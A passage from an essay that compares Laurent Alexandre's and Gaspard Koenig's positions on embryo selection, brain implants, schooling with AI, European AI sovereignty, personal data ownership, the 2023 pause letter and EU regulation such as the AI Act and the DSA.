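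The 5% in the example is still reasonable. Oxley, Wilding and von Stumm (2024), in *DNA and IQ*, pooled later results and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between genetic scores and intelligence. But such scores partly reflect the home that parents with those genes provide, and all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay and colleagues (2022) built a score for years of education from about three million people's data. Its association with education fell by roughly half once they took the parents' scores into account. If a genetic score for IQ lost as much, the 3.6 points would become 1.8.

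Companies promise larger gains. The Guardian (2024), in *US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'*, reported that the firm Heliospect was offering a gain of over six IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. Under the formula, a gain that large requires an r² of about 0.13, with no loss of predictive power within families.

I doubt that embryo selection, Alexandre's remedy, would work even if it added six IQ points. At the rate he gave in 2023, AI gains 3.6 IQ points in about five weeks, while an embryo takes about twenty years to reach the job market. If machines improve as fast as he believes, selection cannot keep anyone level with them.

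Alexandre could reply that he wants to narrow the gaps between people. According to Agence Europe's review, *La Guerre des Intelligences*, he foresees an "ultra-egalitarian society" once technology has removed differences in ability. But if every couple gained 3.6 points, the gaps would stay the same. To close them, the children with the poorest prospects would have to gain most, and they are unlikely to get access first. Alexandre (2024) concedes in a heading of *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT*, the Portuguese translation of the 2023 edition, that the march towards equal intelligence will begin with an explosion of inequalities.

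He told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that implants will get cheaper, as mobile phones did, so access will not be a problem. The chip may get cheaper, but the brain surgery to implant it and treatment at a fertility clinic are much less likely to.

### Implants and brain science in schools

In his interview with Miailhe, Alexandre described devices that would reach the brain through the blood vessels of the neck and connect neurons to databases. Today's experimental implants do less, for people who badly need them. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, showed its first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, playing chess on a computer by moving the cursor with his thoughts. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, gave a man who was losing his ability to speak to ALS an implant that turned his attempts at speech into text. The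 implant got 97.5% of the words right, and he could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute.

This changed the man's life, but a healthy person speaks several times faster than that without an operation. Both devices also carry signals out of the brain, whereas Alexandre's idea requires putting knowledge or ability into it, which is a much harder problem.

He also expects a great deal from brain science in the classroom, where new teaching methods are supposed to come before any surgery. *Les neurosciences dans l'éducation* (Saint-Martin and Lassarade, 2025), a report from the French parliament's office for science and technology, concluded that it has been hard to show that neuroscience is useful in education. Brain imaging mostly confirms what teachers already knew, and teachers avoid the training modules on the subject. Even the education ministry's scientific council, whose president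 is a leading neuroscientist, prefers to compare teaching methods in randomised classroom trials.

One of their cases shows why a brain scan is a poor guide to teaching. When a girl was four, surgeons removed the part of her brain that people normally use to recognise written words. She learned to read anyway, using the other side of her brain, and by eleven she was only a few hundredths of a second slower than other readers. A teacher who had relied on a scan of her brain might have given up on her. The two legislators have a similar worry about genetic explanations of reading difficulties, which they say lead to a paralysing diagnosis and support a kind of social Darwinism.

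Better teaching is still possible, but it is therefore more likely to come from testing methods on pupils than from studying their brains.

### Would augmentation be a free choice?

Alexandre expects anxiety about AI to persuade most parents to accept enhancement, a view quoted in Gènéthique's *Could human intelligence be genetically modified before long*. He often cites a survey in which 38% of Americans favoured choosing embryos to improve a child's chances of entering a good university. In June 2023 he took it as evidence that America had swung massively towards eugenics since ChatGPT appeared. A single survey cannot show a change in opinion, but this one does suggest that the market for embryo selection would be large.

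Nobody would be forcing these parents. Still, suppose every family in a class except one pays for augmentation. The last family is free to refuse, but its child may then come bottom. If it pays too, the ranking returns to what it was before, and every family has borne the expense and the risk. One test is whether parents would want the change if nobody else made it. They would clearly want protection against a disease. They would also have some reason to want a few extra IQ points, which help a child understand a difficult book as well as beat other children to a university place.

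There is still a good liberal case for allowing augmentation. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." An adult who wants an implant is risking her own brain, and a state that forbids it is deciding for her what a proper mind should be. Competitive pressure alone doesn't take away her freedom, since people also learn to type partly because employers expect it. A liberal state could keep augmentation legal and focus on ensuring that people who refuse it can still earn a living.

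Alexandre seems to want something similar for links between brains and machines, because he writes in a heading in the 2023 edition that connection must remain optional. In another heading, he calls neuro-augmentation the vaccine of the twenty-first century. That comparison sits badly with optional connection, since French law makes many infant vaccines compulsory. He also lists "neuro-dictatorship" among his possible futures, where an implant meant to keep people independent of AI would give someone else access to their brains.

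Mill's principle does not support embryo selection, however, because parents are choosing which of several possible children to have, not altering themselves. They can appeal to reproductive freedom, but that is harder to defend as a purely private matter, since the child has to live with the expectations that come with the choice. The child can hardly object to the selection itself, though, because without it her parents would probably have had a different child.

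### Studying with AI

Alexandre's more recent advice does not involve surgery. His book with Olivier Babeau is titled *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), and he told 21News that degree courses and the professions they lead to are completely out of step with the technology. He said that if he were 18, he would found a start-up at once.

This is less of a change than it looks. The 2023 edition already placed the AI-led transformation of schools between 2025 and 2040 and the "transhumanist school" between 2040 and 2060. In his June 2023 debate with Olivier Rey, which the Patriots for Europe Foundation printed with his talk, Alexandre wanted every child to spend at least an hour a day with GPT-4. He also wanted them to have a broad general education, because he thinks technical knowledge now goes out of date in less than five years.

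Rey argued the opposite, that children will use AI well only if they first learn without it. As an examiner for the École polytechnique, France's leading engineering school, he had watched Chinese and Vietnamese candidates with an old-fashioned education overtake the French. He added that technological tools make the intellectually rich richer and the intellectually poor poorer. Alexandre answered that he had never proposed leaving children in front of TikTok for twelve hours a day. He defended general culture warmly but did not respond to the remark about rich and poor.

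It deserved an answer because self-teaching suits people who are already curious and disciplined. Alexandre told 21News that universities had admitted students who were not clever or brave enough to be there, and that today's world is not made for the lazy. Those students are among the people he wanted augmentation to help.

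## Should Europe join the AI race or put limits first?

Alexandre warns countries, much as he warns students, that if they fall behind in AI they will end up depending on countries that haven't. Koenig worries more about what Europe would have to give up to keep pace.

### A digital colony

In his 2017 interview, Alexandre told Miailhe that France and Europe had become a digital colony of the United States and would soon be one of China. He said they exported their best minds, such as Yann LeCun, and imported AI whenever someone opened an app. He called the American giants excellent and said "we are useless", but did not accuse the companies of cheating.

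Alexandre's explanation was mostly about data. Machines learn from it, and the companies that collect the most run huge consumer platforms, which Europe lacks. Europeans had assumed that AI was a matter of writing code, so that IT service companies such as Atos would produce it. European law had also put protecting consumers ahead of building an industry, and it came in 28 national versions with 28 data protection authorities. Alexandre rejected protectionism and wanted a single European data market, leaders who understand technology, and European rivals to Google.

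In a June 2023 talk published by the Patriots for Europe Foundation, Alexandre emphasized money more than he had before. France spent 2.2% of its national income on research, compared with 3.1% in the United States and Germany. A very good AI specialist at a French public institute earned less than 4,000 euros a month, while the leading French experts on language models made at least a million euros a year. He said France would be "the Zimbabwe of 2080" if it missed the shift to AI. Members of the National Rally, France's main far-right party, hosted the conference, and he told them, perhaps out of politeness, that their party thought about AI more than any other.

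On 7 April 2026, Alexandre told a National Assembly fact-finding mission to stop denying how powerful AI already is. Chudeau and Calvez (2026), in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, list him there alongside Olivier Babeau and the former education minister Luc Ferry. In his foreword, Roger Chudeau, who chaired the mission, writes that Europe can consume AI, regulate it or produce it. The recommendations combine regulation and production. The state would buy certified "sovereign" AI tools for schools and consider making AI companies pay towards French culture.

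### Less efficiency, more freedom

Koenig accepts part of Alexandre's diagnosis. He told Napreenko that competition used to make industries more efficient but makes AI less efficient. China has therefore built enormous monopolies that learn from pooled data about the whole population. Koenig would still keep competition and accept the loss of efficiency, because he regards competition as part of personal freedom.

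Koenig treats China as a counterexample. He thinks people should now go there to see a society governed by AI, as Tocqueville went to America to see how democracy would work. Engineers at Alibaba, the online retailer, share data with the police, and nobody there finds this odd. Koenig admits Chinese optimism is contagious. He met Europeans in China who had come to admire facial-recognition cameras in schools, and he noted that France had also approved smart cameras for the Olympics.

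Koenig's later work on ecology makes a slower economy even easier to accept. In a 2024 lecture on nature and freedom, he spoke approvingly of John Stuart Mill's wish for an economy that neither grows nor shrinks.

Europe doesn't make this choice in isolation. If European search engines are less efficient, Europeans will use Google rather than settle for a slower and freer internet. Olivier Rey, who shares many of Koenig's worries about technology, told Alexandre in their debate that any community that falls behind in AI will be dominated, as China was in the nineteenth century. Koenig's position therefore depends on whether Europe can set the terms on which foreign companies operate. His main proposal for doing this is data ownership.

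### How data ownership would work

Koenig explained the idea in a debate with Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, published as Bellanger and Koenig (2018), in *Données personnelles*. He started from the fact that people already trade their data for free services, on terms they can't negotiate. An average American would need two to three months to read all the terms he accepts in a year. Koenig calls this pre-capitalist barter, and would replace it as follows:

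1. The law makes each person the owner of the data she produces. She may use them, earn money from them or part with them. A few rights, such as having data erased or moving them to another service, stay with her whatever she signs.
2. She decides separately about each kind of data. She might give her health records to researchers, keep her location private and sell her shopping history. Brokers or cooperatives would handle the details.
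3. A platform that wants her data pays for them and may use them only as the contract allows. The price depends on their value, so the navigation app Waze would pay a lorry driver more than an occasional motorist.
4. If she refuses, the platform can't take the data, but it may charge her for the service. Koenig himself would pay Waze and keep his location to himself.

The state would check that the contracts were fair, and could collect VAT on the sales.

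Much depends on the price in the fourth step, which Koenig did not limit. Meta introduced a similar scheme in November 2023. Europeans could use Facebook and Instagram free with personalised advertising, or pay 9.99 euros a month on the web for a version without adverts. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros because it had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. Koenig's scheme is more generous because people who agreed would be paid, but those who refused would be in much the same position as Meta's users.

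### Bellanger's objections

Bellanger once favoured data ownership himself, but changed his mind when he concluded that hardly any data concern only one person. He compares personal data to a ball of wool rather than the bag of marbles people imagine, from which they can take one and leave the rest. Someone's address book, for example, is full of other people's details. Similarly, volunteers might let researchers compare their supermarket receipts with cases of colon cancer. If the researchers find a risky shopping pattern, an insurer can then charge more to people who shop that way but took no part in the study.

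Koenig replied that technology would make it possible to divide up shared data. Each person in a group photograph could decide whether software may recognise her, and perhaps earn something from it. That might work for photographs, but it doesn't protect someone who refuses to show an insurer his receipts. The insurer can still guess his diet from other information or treat the refusal as a bad sign. This is a serious problem for Koenig in particular, because a recommendation system trained on data that some people sold can also steer people who sold very little.

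Bellanger also predicted that a data market would end in monopoly. He cited Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, so the value each new user adds is roughly proportional to the number already there. A new user is therefore worth about a thousand times as much to a platform with a billion users as to one with a million, and the larger platform can always outbid the smaller. Koenig answered that ownership would help competition by letting people withdraw. Metcalfe's law probably overstates the advantage, since the billionth viewer's data add little to what a recommendation system has already learned from the others. But Koenig thinks pooled data make AI more efficient, so he can't easily dismiss Bellanger's argument.

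The most practical objection was that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people consent to particular uses, so each resale for a new purpose would require a new consent. Bellanger had asked people what they did with the consent requests that filled their screens when the law took effect, and they said they clicked OK. Koenig expected technical solutions. He granted that the market might fail because it was too complicated or nobody was interested, but he wanted people to be able to try it.

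### What would people get, and who would sell?

One person's data may be worth very little. Koenig was willing to assume 10 or 15 cents for a piece of data, but replied that a grain of wheat is also worth almost nothing, yet a tonne has a price. He also cited an estimate that personal data would be worth 1 trillion euros a year in Europe by 2020. That comes to about 2,000 euros for each of the EU's roughly 500 million people at the time. But the estimate covers the value of data to the whole economy, and platforms would pay only part of that to the people who supply the data.

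Even small sums matter to people who are short of money. After Koenig presented the idea on the television show *Quotidien*, young viewers wrote in to ask where they could collect the cash. If only the poor sell their data, privacy becomes a luxury. Koenig proposes a universal basic income so that people can afford to refuse.

Koenig and Alexandre disagree about basic income, but they mean different things by it. In June 2023 Alexandre called it a "political nightmare" to put everyone less intelligent than GPT-5 on a universal income, from the end of school until the nursing home. He was objecting to an income that replaces work. Koenig wants one that strengthens people's bargaining position, which it could also do for people with jobs.

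Julien Aubert, a member of parliament in the audience, raised a case that a basic income doesn't solve. A lorry driver might sell his data and learn years later that it had helped train the AI that replaced him. Koenig did not address this.

Other critics object to people selling their personal data at all. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and both the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, have rejected the idea that people should own theirs. The CNIL's president told Koenig that people would end up selling their kidneys. Koenig replied that companies already make money from personal data, so a consistent critic would have to support banning Facebook. He also argues that people already sell their work, which comes from them just as their data does. He rejects the idea that the state should protect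 adults from their own bad bargains.

Alain Grangé-Cabane, a member of the Conseil d'État, then asked Koenig what exactly a seller of data gives up, and whether she also sells her right to consent to later uses. Koenig said no, and cited Mill's view that nobody can sell himself into slavery. That is a good answer, but someone who keeps the right to consent and to have her data erased has granted something closer to a licence than a sale, as Bellanger had pointed out. Koenig accepted copyright as the better model. His scheme would then mainly add payment to rights that Europeans already have.

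Alexandre also wants a freer market in data, but he wants European companies to be able to gather billions of records cheaply. Koenig would make them ask people's permission and pay for their data. The two policies conflict on this point because a French start-up would face the same prices as Google with far less money.

### Children and social networks

Koenig opposes protecting adults from themselves but supports protecting children. He told Napreenko that he had proposed a bill to ban social networks for under-16s, and that parents should at least decide until their children turn 15. His main reason was inequality. He said working-class children get smartphones and unlimited video games very early, while the people who build the technology make their own children read. This is consistent with his liberalism, since Mill also applied his principle of liberty only to adults.

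French law has moved slowly in his direction. A law of July 2023 requires a parent's consent before a child under 15 opens an account, but the government did not bring it into force because it conflicted with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly debated a stricter bill, centred on a ban for under-15s. The Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de l’activité de la commission des Affaires culturelles et de l’Éducation* (2026) gives 20 July as the date for a joint committee, where members of both chambers try to agree on a text. It gives no promulgation date, so the bill was not yet law at that point.

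### The call for a pause

In an open letter in March 2023, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Harari, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

In a newspaper column, Koenig called the fear of a superintelligence that destroys all life an old science-fiction fantasy. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he argued that people can make decisions because they have living bodies, so a disembodied machine could want neither good nor evil. He later told Napreenko that he disliked moratoria imposed "for invented reasons".

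The argument from the body doesn't show that such a machine would be safe. A recommender built to maximise viewing time makes people lose sleep without any desire to harm them. A much more capable system could do much more damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

Koenig did want governments to act quickly, however. In the same column, he called ChatGPT a "cognitive nuclear bomb" because it produces plausible statements that nobody can trace to a source. But he doubted that governments would act, writing that they were still preoccupied with productivity and further than ever from being able to coordinate worldwide.

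Alexandre was equally doubtful. He had already told Miailhe that competition between companies and between states made it impossible to stop AI research. In June 2023 he said that if France banned AI, its children would learn Mandarin as their first language and French as a regional option. In the 2023 edition of his book he writes that regulating ChatGPT's successors would require international cooperation, but that the world is at war.

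Alexandre takes the danger more seriously than Koenig does. In 2017 he said that hostile AI might emerge in 20, 200 or 2,000 years, and that humanity's best insurance was to stick together. That advice is hard to reconcile with a race. If a superintelligence turned against people, it would hardly matter whether Californians or Europeans had built it, and competitors in a hurry have a reason to skip safety checks. Alexandre could reply that a country with no AI of its own will have little say when others negotiate limits, which is a reasonable argument for taking part but not for trying to win regardless of the risks.

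### Both policies in 2026

Alexandre's forecast of dependence has held up well. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Mistral AI, the French start-up whose first 105 million euros of funding he welcomed in 2023, is not among the leaders. French politicians have noticed this dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, appeared on 12 May before an inquiry into France's digital dependence. Molierac (2026) reports in *Souveraineté et emplois* that the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, answered senators' questions about the government's strategy in November.

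His explanation is less convincing, because the gap opened long before the EU's AI Act. He told Miailhe that Europeans had been missing the digital revolution for thirty years. By his own figures, Germany spends as large a share of its income on research as the United States, yet it has no leading AI laboratory. DeepMind began in London in 2010, but Google bought it four years later. Europe seems to have lacked companies rich enough to fund years of expensive research more than it lacked talent or permission.

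Looser rules may therefore help less than Alexandre hopes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay saves money for companies that sell these systems, but it won't help anyone train a frontier model. Applicants and pupils must also wait longer for the safeguards.

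Koenig can point to Meta's fine as evidence that Europe can regulate technology it doesn't build. This works as long as companies want European customers more than they mind the rules. A commission's report on generative AI, published by the Élysée, the French president's office, also addresses his concern in a section on how such tools impair people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

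Yet the law barely covers the kind of steering Koenig writes about. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that tricks a confused man out of his savings. It would not cover a video app that starts the next film automatically, because a wasted evening is not significant harm. Koenig's universal nudge consists mostly of cases like the video app.

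The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. But platforms can keep the profiled version as the default, and people who let the next film play automatically are unlikely to look for the other one.
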